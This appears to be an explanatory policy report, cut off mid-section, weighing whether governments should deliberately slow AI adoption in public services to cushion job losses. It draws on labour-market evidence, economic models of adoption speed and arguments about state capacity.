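# Should governments slow AI adoption in public services to cushion job losses?

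## The question and where governments stand

Governments employ nearly a fifth of workers in rich countries, and they decide how fast their own offices adopt artificial intelligence (AI). Software can now read forms, draft letters and sort claims, so a benefits agency that installs it needs fewer clerks for the same number of claims. If private employers are cutting or freezing office jobs at the same time, the clerks the agency lets go and the young people it no longer hires will have fewer jobs to apply for. The question is whether governments should respond with a deliberate slowdown, which means choosing, for the sake of employment, to use less AI in their own services than they could. "Public services" here means work that the state both pays for and runs, such as tax administration, benefits, schools, health care and inspection.

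### Four policies that are easy to confuse

Suppose an office has 100 clerks, and software could do the work of 30 of them. Under a deliberate slowdown, the office doesn't use the software, or uses it for only a few tasks, and all 100 clerks carry on as before. Under a no-dismissal rule, a law or agreement that lets an employer introduce AI but not dismiss staff because of it, the office installs the software, keeps all 100 clerks and has to find a use for 30 clerks' worth of time. If the government hires more people, it adds jobs somewhere, perhaps in home care, and how the office uses its software is a separate decision. Under a job guarantee, a standing public offer of a paid job to anyone who wants one, the office can shrink to 70 clerks, and the 30 who leave get the same offer as a bank teller who lost a job.

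Each policy uses the public payroll as a buffer, with the state keeping or creating jobs so that total employment falls less when private demand for workers falls. Only slowing AI adoption also gives up what the software could do. A government can combine the policies, but calling for more public jobs does not imply calling for slower AI, and few authors call for slower AI. Tawil (2026), in *The AI Labor Debate*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, comes close. Tawil lists "selectively slowing adoption" among the responses that mass displacement of office workers would require, along with creating jobs, matching people to them and redistributing the gains. But that list concerns the whole economy, and Tawil's recommendations are limited to collecting better data and running trials of wage insurance and training.

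A slowdown reduces adoption speed, which is how quickly AI spreads to the tasks it will eventually take over, but not the number of those tasks. Its benefit therefore depends on the reallocation rate, the share of affected workers who move to a different kind of work each year. If very few workers move, the delay mostly postpones the job losses.

Employers can cut posts without dismissing anyone by not replacing staff who resign or retire, which is called attrition. If 7% of clerks leave each year, a hypothetical office of 100 shrinks to about 70 in five years. Labour hoarding is the opposite, keeping workers when there is currently too little work for them. Firms do this in short recessions because they expect to need the same people again. Creating public jobs can also cause the loss of private ones, which is called crowding out. For example, a council's new posts may draw care workers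 away from private homes, which then close beds.

Governments may also slow AI adoption to protect citizens from bad decisions, like those that faulty automated systems have already made about people's benefits. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, holds that governments have a special responsibility to minimise harm when they use AI. In *How artificial intelligence is accelerating the digital government journey*, it names law enforcement, immigration control, welfare benefits and fraud prevention as the sensitive areas. This kind of caution can end when a system passes its tests, but a slowdown meant to protect jobs would have to continue even if the software made no mistakes. This report considers only the second kind.

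### How many jobs, and whose

Government employment averaged 18.4% of total employment across OECD countries in 2023, though the share varied widely between countries, according to the OECD's *Employment in general government*, part of its *Government at a Glance* series.

| Country or group | Government share of employment, 2023 |
|---|---|
| Norway | 30.1% |
| Sweden | 28.2% |
| Denmark | 27.3% |
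| Finland | 25.2% |
| OECD average | 18.4% |
| Chile, Japan, Korea | below 10% |

*Public Employment in Europe* (2026), by KDZ, an Austrian centre for research on public administration, puts the figure for the European Union alone at 18.8%. Since 2019, the OECD average has risen by 0.3 percentage points, while the British share has risen by 1.1 points and the French share has fallen by 0.9. Countries differ partly because of who employs the workers. In some, most nurses and teachers work for the state, while in others they work for publicly funded private or non-profit bodies. Governments in the second group have fewer jobs that they can decide on their own to keep.

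Public employment is a much smaller buffer in poorer countries. In *Do policymakers underappreciate public employment?*, Herrera Gutierrez and Hasnain (2026) use World Bank data to report that high-income countries have 87 public employees per 1,000 people, while low-income countries have 23. They also report that half of all public jobs are in critical services such as education, health, social security and public safety, and a further 20% are in public administration.

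These jobs are not equally exposed to AI. Economists usually measure exposure as the share of an occupation's tasks that could be done in half the time or less, without loss of quality, using a language model and suitable software. *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation* (Ahn and Carollo, 2026), a study by two economists at the US Federal Reserve Board, sorts American occupations on this scale. Bookkeeping clerks, billing clerks, claims processors, data entry keyers and file clerks have at least three quarters of their tasks exposed. Secretaries, general office clerks, receptionists and accountants fall between half and three quarters, school teachers and registered nurses between a quarter and half, and care aides and cleaners below a quarter. The scale covers the whole economy, but a claims processor in a benefits office does much the same work as one in an insurance firm,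 so the public jobs most open to automation are the clerical ones in tax, benefits, records and general administration.

If public administration makes up a fifth of government jobs, and government jobs are 18.4% of all jobs, then administration accounts for a little under 4% of total employment in an average OECD country. This is a rough estimate of the group's size. The two figures come from data sets that count differently, and the estimate leaves out clerks in hospitals and schools but includes inspectors and policy staff. Even so, a slowdown confined to office automation can protect only a few jobs in every hundred.

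Women hold a large share of these jobs. They make up 46% of the public workforce worldwide and 33% of the private workforce, according to Herrera Gutierrez and Hasnain. In Australia's central administration, 62% of office assistants were women in 2023, according to OECD data that the platform OEC republishes. Economists at HEC Paris and the Banque de France, the French central bank, found that women are 63% of the 4.5 million employees most exposed to generative AI across the French economy, compared with 49.5% of all employees, as Loupia (2026) reported in *Les femmes occupent 63 % des postes les plus exposés à l'IA*. Accounting, administrative and secretarial staff are the most exposed.

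### AI and jobs in 2026

The case for slowing adoption depends on a labour shock, a fall in demand for some kinds of work that is faster than the workers affected can find other jobs. So far the evidence points to a narrow shock. The most cited American numbers come from *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a Stanford study of monthly payrolls covering between 3.5 and 5 million employees at firms that use the payroll company ADP. From November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, to June 2026, employment in these firms grew by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. The researchers find no sign of economy-wide displacement.

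Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and rose by about 10% in the other three. The main finding is that the exposed occupations employ 19% fewer young people than they would if their numbers had grown as fast as in less exposed work (0.89 divided by 1.10 is 0.81). The shortfall was 15% a year earlier. Older workers show no comparable gap. The shortfall comes mainly from reduced hiring, with little from extra departures, and it appears more where people use AI to replace tasks than where they use it as an aid.

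The researchers do not claim that AI caused all this. The gap shrinks when they take education into account, and some of the divergence began before generative AI. The gap is also larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), their summary of the update, reports that this difference between the sources is mostly in education, health care and public administration. The numbers are therefore least certain in the sectors where the state does most of its hiring.

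Ahn and Carollo reach a similar result from a different source, the US household survey of employment. Between the end of 2022 and mid-2026, the unemployment rate of workers in the most exposed occupations rose by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 0.4 points in the two least exposed groups. The most exposed group is only 4% of the labour force. Its members lost their jobs only slightly more often than before, but took longer to find new ones. Ahn and Carollo estimate, with considerable uncertainty, that language models have raised the natural rate of unemployment, the level that persists when the economy is neither overheated nor slack, by about 0.2 points. They also see some recovery in hiring for exposed workers in the first half of 2026.

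Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found the same pattern in France. Their Banque de France note, *Generative AI* (October 2026), reports that permanent hiring of young people has dropped more in exposed occupations since late 2022. Contract terminations have fallen too, and firms that use AI intensively do not differ significantly from others in total staff. Le Monde Informatique, in *IA générative*, put the drop at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. Journal du Net, in *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026), reported a 28% fall in junior hiring for office occupations. The French Treasury's economists at DG Trésor are more cautious. They hold that studies cannot yet determine AI's total effect on employment, though they see the first redundancies in finance and IT.

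Canada's evidence is mixed. Statistics Canada's *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026) found that employment generally grew from November 2022 to December 2025, regardless of an occupation's potential exposure to AI. In November 2026 the agency found little sign that AI explains the decline in youth hiring, as MoneySense reported in *Little evidence AI to blame for decline in youth hiring*. Researchers at the Bank of Canada found that job-finding rates have worsened for highly exposed workers relative to others, while separation rates have stayed about equal. They estimate that the gap between the most and least exposed workers was 13.9 percentage points in 2025, compared with 2.2 points in 2015–2019, according to The Logic, a Canadian business publication. These findings are compatible up to a point, because total employment can keep growing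 while people who have lost a job find it harder to return to work. But the two institutions do seem to lean different ways on whether AI is the reason young Canadians struggle.

Most of this evidence points to reduced hiring. A rule against dismissals protects people who already have public jobs, but few workers in jobs exposed to AI have so far lost them. To help the young people whom firms no longer hire, governments would need to keep recruiting as well as keep their existing staff.

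### Public offices are already slow

The OECD says that governments use AI less than the private sector does, but the size of the gap is harder to establish. In the OECD's 2023 index of digital government, 70% of the countries covered had used AI to improve internal processes, but only 33% had used it to improve the design and delivery of policy. A single project may be enough for a country to count. The OECD's *Implementation challenges that hinder the strategic use of AI in government* cites a European Commission collection of nearly 1,500 public-sector uses, 58% of which were still in planning, development or pilot.

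Genre and Parpais of the Banque de France surveyed some 7,000 firms in early 2026. Two-thirds of those with 20 or more employees used generative AI, mostly in support functions. Subtracting the European figure from this one would not show how far governments lag behind firms, because the European collection dates from 2024 and its figure is a share of projects, not of organisations. In a survey by the consultancy Deloitte in 14 countries, many companies, like many public bodies, had moved fewer than a third of their generative AI experiments into full use.

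The causes of slow adoption are better documented than its extent. The OECD puts a lack of skills first. In Britain, 70% of government bodies named skills as a barrier, and in a survey of 2,000 Australian public servants, 92% had received no training in AI. The next barrier is data. Governments hold enormous amounts of it, but some records exist only on paper, and agencies often cannot share the rest because the rules forbid it, are unclear, or require months of approvals. New tools are also hard to connect to old IT systems, costs are uncertain, there is little guidance, and officials are wary of risk.

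An administration without its own specialists buys AI from outside, paying three to four times as much per person for contractors as for employees. Because it relies on outside suppliers, it builds up less of the knowledge it would need to judge the next offer. The OECD calls this a vicious cycle.

Much of the current delay in adopting AI is not a policy to protect jobs. A slowdown is deliberate only where an office has the people, data and systems to use AI but holds back. Where those are missing, announcing a slowdown would change little for now. Slow adoption does not keep jobs safe either, because a government that wants a smaller payroll, as the Dutch and New Zealand governments do, can cut it before the new tools work.

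## The case for slowing down: time for workers to adjust

In 1920 more than 14% of British people worked in farming and mining, and by 2016 the share was close to 1%. When an occupation shrinks over several generations, older workers retire and young people choose something else. American textile workers had much less time to adjust when Chinese imports arrived, and many lived in the same few places and struggled to find other work. In The Irish Times' *Why do politicians want AI to go faster?* (2026), a reprint from the Financial Times, the columnist compares these two cases and questions the hurry over AI. Rachel Reeves, the British finance minister, wants the fastest AI adoption in the G7 group of rich countries, while 60% of registered voters in a US poll thought AI use was moving too quickly.

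A case for slowing AI in public services has to show that rapid adoption does harm of its own, apart from how many jobs AI eventually takes, and that private firms ignore this harm. It also has to show that a government can reduce the harm by adopting AI more slowly in its own offices, and that the benefits of doing so outweigh the drawbacks. Economists have modelled the speed of adoption and the behaviour of firms in some detail, but their models leave out the government as an employer, so the second part needs checking separately.

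### A queue that some workers leave

Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Too Fast to Adjust*, models an economy in which AI eventually takes over a fixed share of jobs. Levy Yeyati, an economist at Universidad Torcuato Di Tella in Buenos Aires, keeps that share constant and varies only the speed. Adoption follows a logistic curve, which starts slowly, speeds up in the middle and flattens out as it nears the end. The share of workers who lose their jobs in a given year is

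S × v × a × (1 − a)

where S is the share of jobs that AI eventually takes, v is the adoption speed, and a is the fraction of that eventual adoption that has already happened. The product a × (1 − a) is largest when adoption is half complete, where it equals one quarter. Peak displacement is therefore

S × v / 4

Doubling the speed of AI adoption doubles the number of people who lose their jobs in the worst year, but the total over the whole transition stays the same.

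In the model, workers who lose their jobs enter a pool where they search and retrain. In the main calibration, a fifth of the pool moves each year into work that AI cannot do. Others give up and leave the labour force permanently. The rate at which they give up rises when people join the pool faster than others leave it for new jobs, and when wages in the remaining jobs fall. Those wages fall because every retrained worker adds to the supply of labour there. With Levy Yeyati's numbers, and wages at their starting level, nobody gives up until arrivals run about 8% ahead of placements. Once wages have fallen by a fifth, some people give up even when placements exceed arrivals.

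Levy Yeyati compares two economies that both automate 35% of jobs, one at a speed of 0.15 and the other at 1.00. Displacement peaks at about 1.3% of workers a year after 20 years in the slow economy, and at almost 9% after 3 years in the fast one. In the long run, 93.2% of the working-age population is still in the labour force in the slow economy, compared with 85.3% in the fast one.

The people who stay in work do better in the fast economy, where wages end at 85% of their starting level, compared with 80% in the slow one, because fewer people compete for the same jobs. Total labour income, added up over the years, is also higher in the fast economy until about year 76, and the difference at the end is only 0.7%. Workers as a group earn about the same either way, so the case for the slow economy depends on how much it matters that people have work.

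Levy Yeyati weighs the output gained by automating sooner against the costs of unemployment and of people leaving work for good. The best speed comes out at 0.36, well below an "illustrative" market speed of 0.90. Firms automate too fast because each one counts its own savings and ignores what its dismissals do to everyone else in the pool, who wait longer for work and earn less, and some of whom never return.

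### How much weight the model can bear

The market speed of 0.90 is an illustration. Levy Yeyati's table of realistic values, based on surveys of AI adoption, puts the speed between 0.3 and 0.6. At 0.6 the market is moving too fast, but at 0.3 it is already slower than the best speed, and slowing it further would do harm. Current data do not settle which is closer. According to a Federal Reserve speech of February 2026, 17% of US businesses were using AI in December 2025, as were about 30% of those with more than 250 employees. The speech also described the spread of generative AI as very fast by historical standards. But a firm that uses AI may have handed over very few of its tasks, and job losses come from handing over tasks.

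The result also depends on how bad it is to leave the labour force for good. Levy Yeyati treats a year outside it as five times as bad as a year of unemployment. According to the calibration table, this figure is to be chosen so that the model reproduces the gap between the market's speed and the best speed, which makes the size of the gap partly an assumption. If leaving for good were no worse than being unemployed, slowing down might not be the best policy in the model.

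Some of the model's simplifications also make the case for slowing down look stronger. Levy Yeyati leaves out the wage gains that come from higher output, and acknowledges that this makes the calculated case for intervention an upper bound. In an extension where AI creates new kinds of work, the case for going slowly weakens as those jobs appear faster. Although the model is about limited retraining capacity, its training system places a fifth of the pool each year however long the queue gets, so crowding does harm only by discouraging people. Levy Yeyati assumes the strength of that effect and leaves the empirical test to later work.

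A second model supports and quantifies the basic mechanism. *Too fast to adjust: AI adoption speed and finite adjustment capacity* (2026), a November paper with nearly the same title, compares a slow transition with one in which AI goes from 10% to 90% of its eventual adoption in 4.4 years, 70% less time than the slow one takes. On Levy Yeyati's scale, the slow and fast speeds are about 0.3 and 1.0. AI would have to raise labour productivity by a further 7.2% at full adoption for the faster path to match the slower one in welfare, and by 12.0% to match it in market output. Gains that large are possible given how capable AI has become, so whether slowing down is worthwhile depends on how productive AI proves to be. The paper also finds that when retraining capacity is scarce enough, many workers leave even on the slow path, so speeding up adds less harm. A slowdown therefore does most good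 where the training system is adequate but easily overwhelmed.

Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Too Old to Adjust*, assumes that older displaced workers complete retraining at 60% of the rate of younger ones and give up more readily. The best speed of adoption in the model is about 0.35 when three quarters of displaced workers are young, but about 0.24 when only 35% are. This seems to conflict with evidence from 2026 that AI has mostly hurt people in their early twenties. Levy Yeyati argues that the young can lose more jobs at first while the old make up most of those who leave work for good. Delay also does harm when the workforce is ageing, because the people who eventually have to move will be older. In the model, though, this rarely outweighs the harm done by speed.

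### What a government could take off the peak

Suppose AI eventually takes 30% of jobs. If adoption takes about 11 years to go from 10% to 90% of its final level, 3% of workers lose their jobs in the worst year. If it takes five and a half years, 6% do. Suppose also that the government employs about 18% of workers, as it does in the average OECD country, and, for simplicity, that its jobs are as exposed to AI as private ones. If the government adopts no AI while private adoption peaks, displacement in the worst year of the faster case falls from 6% of workers to 82% of that, or about 4.9%.

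| Illustrative case, 30% of jobs eventually automated | Share of workers displaced in the worst year | Share displaced in total |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone adopts at speed 0.4 | 3.0% | 30% |
| Everyone adopts at speed 0.8 | 6.0% | 30% |
| Speed 0.8, government follows three years behind | 5.3% | 30% |
| Speed 0.8, government does not adopt | 4.9% | 24.6% |
| Speed 0.8, only public administration (4% of jobs) does not adopt | 5.8% | 28.8% |

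If the government refuses to adopt AI at all, the peak falls by as much as it would if adoption across the whole economy slowed from a speed of 0.8 to about 0.66. In Levy Yeyati's calibration, about 11% of the working-age population leaves the labour force for good at a speed of 0.36, and about 15% at 1.00. If exit rises evenly between those two speeds, a slowdown of this size keeps a little under 1% of the working-age population from leaving, or more than 300,000 people in a country with 40 million of working age. This estimate is crude and assumes that the public jobs do not crowd out private ones, but it is the best figure in favour of the slowdown, and it isn't trivial.

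Most of the displacement remains, however, even when the government refuses AI entirely. Private employers displace nearly 5% of all workers in the worst year, more than 1.5 times the share if everyone had adopted at 0.4. More realistic policies do less. If the government adopts AI three years after the private sector, the peak falls by 0.7 percentage points, and if it holds back only in its administrative offices, the peak falls by 0.2. Those offices are more exposed to AI than the average workplace, but even if their jobs were twice as exposed, the reduction would be only about half a point.

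Refusing to adopt AI reduces total job losses only while the government keeps refusing. When it adopts, the remaining 5.4% of workers lose their jobs too. By then fewer displaced workers may be looking for jobs, which is the purpose of waiting, but fewer than 3% of workers a year seem to leave disrupted occupations, so a three-year pause would not reduce the number much. The government would also have to time its pause to cover the peak in private-sector job losses, and nobody can tell that adoption has reached its halfway point until later. Public offices tend to adopt AI late anyway, so some of this delay will happen without any policy.

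### Why slowing automation can be efficient

Levy Yeyati's argument depends on society placing a high value on keeping people in work. Beraja and Zorzi (2024), in *Inefficient Automation*, reach a similar conclusion without that assumption. In their model, slowing automation is worthwhile even if the government doesn't care about equality.

This result arises because displaced workers take a long time to move to another occupation and can borrow very little in the meantime. A machine operator whose job disappears expects to earn less for some years and then recover part of the loss. Ideally the operator would borrow against those later earnings to pay the bills now, but banks rarely lend on that basis. An extra €100 today is therefore worth much more to the operator than to a shareholder with savings. The firm makes its decisions on the shareholder's terms, so it invests in automation that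 lowers the operator's income in the years when the operator most needs the money. If the firm automated more slowly, the operator would gain more from the extra income in those years than others would lose from the delay.

Beraja and Zorzi fit the model to the United States from 1980, when about 56% of workers had routine jobs. Without intervention, half of the eventual automation happens within 16 years. The best policy stretches this to 22 years by taxing investment in automation. The tax starts at about 5%, rises to between 6.5% and 7% over a decade, and disappears around year 25. They measure each group's gain or loss as the fixed percentage change in consumption that would affect its welfare equally. Workers in the automated occupations gain 0.80%, other workers lose 0.19%, and later generations lose 0.08%, for an overall gain of 0.20%. Their 2022 draft put the overall gain at about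 4%, so the figure depends on which version of the paper is quoted.

An overall gain of 0.20% is small, but to help displaced workers as much as the tax does, the government would have to give them an average of about $19,000 each, or around $1.1 trillion in total. By comparison, Congress budgeted $551 million in 2022 for Trade Adjustment Assistance, which supports Americans who lose their jobs to imports. The gains from slowing down are also larger when automation widens the pay gap between occupations faster than it did after 1980, as AI could well do.

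Lehr and Restrepo (2024), in *Optimal Gradualism*, study how large such a tax should be and when it should end. In their model, a new technology lowers wages in some groups of jobs, and workers leave those jobs at a steady rate. The right tax depends on how many workers have yet to leave, how much more they need an extra euro than other people do, and how strongly the technology lowers their pay. The tax falls to zero as workers leave, because fewer people need its protection.

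Lehr and Restrepo apply this to the automation of routine jobs in the United States from the mid-1980s, including clerical work, and to the surge of imports from China. They find that both justify temporary taxes of roughly 5 to 10%. For automation, the tax is 7.5 to 10% in the first decade and then declines. Without it, workers in the disrupted jobs lose the equivalent of 1 to 3% of their consumption, while everyone else gains 8%. The tax leaves the disrupted workers 2 to 4 points better off, turning their loss into a gain of up to 1%, and reduces everyone else's gain by 1 to 2 points. In the most cautious version, the tax on technology that replaces clerks is 4.5% in 1996, compared with 6.1% for technology that replaces production workers.

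One of their results favours a slowdown more than the tax rates do. When workers can save, the best policy blocks the new technology completely for about five years. Workers use the time to build up savings and look for other work, much as they would if the government had announced the change well in advance. A complete block does little harm at that stage because firms would have spent very little on the technology anyway. A government considering this for AI would have to judge whether the technology is still at that stage, and software that already reads forms and drafts letters cheaply probably isn't.

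### Taxing a tool and refusing it

Beraja and Zorzi recommend a tax, as do Lehr and Restrepo. Buyers can still use a taxed technology if it saves enough to justify the extra price, whereas a deliberate slowdown in public offices means going without it.

Suppose a benefits office spends €100 on staff time to process a batch of claims. One program does the work for €95 and another for €60. A 10% tax raises the prices to €104.50 and €66, so the office turns down the expensive program and still buys the cheap one. Society loses the €5 that the expensive program would have saved. An office that refuses AI altogether also loses the €40 from the cheap one. Unlike refusing AI, the tax also raises money that the government can give to the workers who lost out.

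The savings lost by holding back AI tools rise much faster than the number of tools held back. Suppose the possible savings on an office's tasks are spread evenly from nothing to 50% of each task's staff costs. If the office skips every tool that saves less than 10%, it rejects a fifth of the tools and gives up savings worth 1% of its total staff costs. If it refuses them all, it rejects five times as many and gives up 25%.

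Lehr and Restrepo draw the same distinction mathematically. A small tax helps disrupted workers immediately and barely reduces output, because the purchases it prevents were hardly worth making. If the technology itself improves more slowly, workers get the same help, but the whole economy loses output from the first day. They calculate that if automation technology had advanced 50% more slowly, total welfare would have been 0.42% lower, even with no tax in place. Counting everyone's welfare equally, they find no gain from slower progress for either automation or Chinese imports.

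A government that refuses software slows adoption only in its own services. Private firms keep improving the software, and the government may later buy a better version for less. But refusing it wastes labor, as a general slowdown would, because people spend hours on work that a machine could do for a fraction of the cost.

Lehr and Restrepo recommend a tax because a government can't easily tell which people have lost income to a new technology and which have lost it for other reasons. If it could, it would do better to pay the people affected by the technology directly and leave the technology alone. A government can identify those people when they are its own staff. The benefits office knows which clerks the €60 program replaces, so it could buy the program, pay those clerks up to €40 for the same hours while they retrain, and spend no more than before. This would not reduce crowding, though,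 because the clerks would still compete with people from private firms for training places and vacancies. The best argument for a public slowdown is therefore that people from private firms would face less competition for both.

To follow the economists more closely, a government could build a tax of this kind into its purchasing rules. When comparing software that replaces staff with the cost of doing the work by hand, it would add 5 to 10% to the software's price, and it would phase out this surcharge over a couple of decades. This would slow adoption, since the government would reject some tools to protect jobs, but most of the worthwhile ones would go ahead. Beraja and Zorzi suggest something similar for private firms. They note that tax systems often subsidise investment, and that governments could temporarily cut the subsidies for automation. A finance ministry that pays for AI projects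 out of a special fund could do the same by spending the fund more slowly.

### Choosing which tools to adopt

Governments can choose which kinds of AI to adopt as well as how quickly to adopt them. In *Steering Technological Progress*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2026) write that whether an innovation is good for workers depends on whether it makes their labour more valuable, how well paid the affected workers are, and how much of the product's cost is wages. In a 2021 draft, they gave the example of intelligent assistants that make people more productive. A benefits office might choose between software that decides claims and software that collects the documents for a caseworker who decides them. If it chose the second, it could adopt AI quickly and still need its caseworkers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the shortfall in young people's jobs mainly where AI replaces tasks, which gives this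 idea some support.

In *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) argue that incentives, past investments and a widespread belief in automation lead firms and developers to neglect pro-worker AI. Their nine policy proposals include targeted investments in health care and education, where the state is the largest employer in many countries. They want governments to change what AI is used for, which doesn't require slower adoption.

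There is also a case for being selective about automating junior work. Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia (2026), in *Immiserizing Automation*, study early-career jobs that prepare people for better ones. They find that automating junior tasks makes the economy poorer in the long run if the technology is only just productive enough for firms to adopt, because fewer people become experienced workers. If it is sufficiently more productive than that, output and welfare rise. A tax office that trains its future inspectors on simple cases therefore has a reason to turn down the €95 program, and possibly a reason to accept the €60 one. This is a better argument than the queue for protecting entry-level jobs.

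Korinek and Stiglitz also find that steering technology is worth more where the safety net is less efficient. Lehr and Restrepo similarly find that the best taxes on automation are smaller and end sooner once they include the insurance that American taxes and benefits already provide. Slowing AI adoption in public services therefore seems to help least where workers most need it. The Nordic countries, with their large public workforces, could reduce peak job losses the most, but they need this least because their benefits are generous. Poor countries, where people have little to fall back on, employ too few public workers to make much difference. Korinek and Stiglitz conclude that the case for steering grows at first as AI makes labour less valuable, but shrinks beyond a certain point, when governments do better to redistribute income.

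Szkróbka (2026), an economist at the SGH Warsaw School of Economics, argues that taxing AI becomes optimal when people who do cognitive work start to consider manual jobs. By that standard, a government would not hold AI back until its office workers were considering jobs in warehouses or on building sites, even if AI had already begun to spread.

### A government has no competitors to fear

A defender of the slowdown can reply that comparing the state with private firms is unfair. A firm that waits while its rivals automate loses customers, and a country that taxes automation may lose factories to its neighbours, but a tax office has no competitors. A government can hold back on its own, without a law that binds private employers or an agreement with other countries. When somebody leaves the labour force for good, the government also loses taxes and often pays benefits. Firms ignore these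 costs, so the government has more reason than any other employer to take the queue into account.

The reply is right about competition, but waiting has other drawbacks. The office that refuses the €60 program still spends €40 more than it needs to on every batch, and taxpayers or claimants bear the cost. Without competitors, there is also little pressure to end the slowdown, although in the models it has to be temporary. Beraja and Zorzi's tax is gone by year 25. When Lehr and Restrepo let workers decide how hard to look for new jobs, the tax has to fall faster, and in some versions it becomes a subsidy for automation, because protected workers have less reason to move, just as a clerk whose office never changes has little reason to train for other work.

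In 1990 Colombia's government planned to open the country to trade gradually. It then cut most tariffs within two years, because it feared that firms would not believe in a slow reform and that opponents would stop it halfway. Lehr and Restrepo calculate that the best policy would have kept a quarter of the original protection after ten years. They find that the reform's actual speed would have been justified only if a fifth of the affected workers had changed jobs each year, and they estimate that about 3% did. The government probably went too fast for its workers. But its worry that a gradual reform would never be finished applies just as well to public offices, where unions, managers and ministers may all find it easier to extend a pause than to end it.

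Levy Yeyati's model makes the strongest case for going slowly, but Levy Yeyati does not recommend protecting workers by holding technology back. The paper lists the timing of public procurement, liability rules and industry standards as ways for governments to influence the speed of adoption, but treats retraining as more important. The more people the training system can place, the faster the best speed of adoption, so the right policy is to "invest in retraining capacity and then let adoption accelerate". Training places available before the system is most crowded do far more good than places added at that point, because that is when people are most likely to give up.

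The most defensible version of the slowdown is a delay of a few years, with a published end date, while the government builds up training places and helps people to move. But training costs money, and the delay would postpone savings from cheap software that could help pay for it.

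## The case for adopting quickly

One reason for governments to adopt AI quickly is that delay would postpone the savings. Another is that officials who do not use AI may be unable to understand or respond to what companies, criminals and foreign states do with it. Both reasons support installing the benefits office's software now, but they lead to different conclusions about what should happen to its clerks.

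### A government that falls behind

*The AI Adoption Gap* (Vaintrob, 2025) makes the competence argument for the US federal government, and Vaintrob thinks much of it applies to other democracies. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, published the essay in April. Vaintrob starts from evidence that the government already trails the private sector in adopting AI. Private job adverts were four times as likely as public ones to relate to AI, and the difference was growing. Public-sector professionals reported using AI less than most Americans did. The Department of Defense accounted for 70 to 90% of federal AI contracts, so civilian agencies were further behind than the government as a whole.

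Vaintrob expects the gap to widen because the obstacles that already slow governments down will mostly persist, while companies that use AI well gain money and experience that help them use the next version well. Vaintrob adds that if AI progress accelerates, a government that stays the same number of years behind will fall further behind in capability.

That last step depends on how one measures the gap. Suppose AI's capability doubles every year and the government is always two years behind. If firms have tools rated 4, the government has tools rated 1, a difference of 3. Three years later the ratings are 32 and 8. The difference has grown to 24, but firms' tools are still four times as capable. For reading claim forms, neither the difference nor the ratio matters much, because an old tool can do the job. The gap matters more for a fraud investigator facing criminals with the newest tools,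 or a regulator trying to work out what a company's latest model can do.

Vaintrob fears two outcomes if adoption stays slow. One is a collapse of state capacity, in which the government still exists but can no longer deal with the changes AI brings. Companies would in effect regulate themselves, and the parts of the state that did use AI, such as the military, would take over work from those that didn't. The other is late, rushed adoption. Pressure to automate builds for years until a crisis or a new political priority leads agencies to install powerful systems with little testing and few staff who understand them. By then the government may have fewer suppliers to choose from, and so less bargaining power, and the systems will be capable of more serious mistakes.

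Slowing adoption to protect jobs could lead to a rush later. The tools would keep improving during the slowdown, so the possible savings would grow each year, and a budget crisis could end the policy abruptly. An office would then lose in one or two years the posts it might otherwise have shed over ten, which could produce the peak in job losses that the slowdown was supposed to prevent. A published end date helps only if the office uses the wait to test software and train people to use it.

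### What Vaintrob wants governments to do

Vaintrob favors measures that make AI adoption both faster and safer, rather than adopting AI everywhere as fast as possible. No single policy controls the pace across the federal government. Speeding up adoption everywhere could override important safeguards for tiny gains, while slowing it down everywhere would block valuable and fairly safe uses. Vaintrob recommends that agencies repair their data systems, pay technical staff enough to compete with private employers, train existing staff and let them experiment with low-risk uses. Agencies should also be able to buy a product that another agency has already vetted.

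Other measures are mainly about safety. The government should be able to test advanced models itself, keep its interests as a buyer of AI from influencing how it regulates AI companies, and prepare backups for automated systems. Those backups may include qualified staff who can step in when a system fails, which is a reason to keep some clerks who know how to process claims by hand.

Vaintrob also names the agencies that should move first, including the National Institute of Standards and Technology (which tests AI systems), the agencies responsible for cybersecurity and export controls, the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the State Department. Offices that process benefit claims are not on the list. A government could therefore adopt AI quickly in the agencies that deal with its dangers and slowly in the clerical offices where a slowdown would protect the most jobs. The best argument against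 this split is that a state learns to use AI by using it on ordinary work. That justifies some AI use in every office, but not as much as possible.

Vaintrob proposes preparing substitutes in case the government stays slow anyway. Independent auditors could check AI companies, countries such as the Netherlands or Britain could build institutions to govern AI, and teams of experts could stand ready to join agencies in a crisis.

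### Objections to the competence argument

Critics worry that adoption could weaken a government's control over AI companies. If a tax office runs on one company's model, restricting that company disrupts tax collection, which gives ministers a reason to leave it alone. Vaintrob accepts that growing reliance may weaken oversight, and suggests that Microsoft may already have this kind of advantage in Washington. But a government without its own experts becomes dependent on a supplier even more easily, because it cannot compare products, supervise the supplier or build anything itself. This reply justifies hiring experts more than buying software, since a government could employ people to test models without running its benefits system on one.

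Another objection is that governments lack the will to regulate AI, not the ability. Better software for officials won't make politicians write strict rules if they fear losing investment. But effective rules need both will and ability. A scandal can change what politicians want within weeks, while an agency needs years to recruit specialists and rebuild its systems. If it hasn't done that work beforehand, the government can do little when politicians decide to act.

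Government purchases also give AI companies more revenue, which could speed up the development of dangerous systems. Vaintrob concedes that more government use would probably boost investment and leave society less time to prepare. The effect is likely to be small, since private customers and investors supply most of the money. An older worry is that a more capable state is not always a better one, and Vaintrob warns that whoever controls the government's AI could use it to subvert democracy.

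The case is weakest in its evidence that gradual adoption is much safer than a rapid increase. Vaintrob gives good reasons to think so, but doesn't compare agencies that adopted AI gradually with agencies that rushed. The claim is plausible and fits the vicious cycle of reliance on outside suppliers that the OECD describes, but nobody can say how many job losses each year of early practice would justify.

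### From automatable tasks to fewer posts

The savings argument starts from a July 2024 estimate by the Tony Blair Institute, founded by the former British prime minister, that AI could partly automate more than 40% of public-sector tasks and save a fifth of workers' time (*Can AI replace government jobs?*, a Bloomberg analysis in The Straits Times, 2026). The institute added that governments could decide how quickly to realise these gains.

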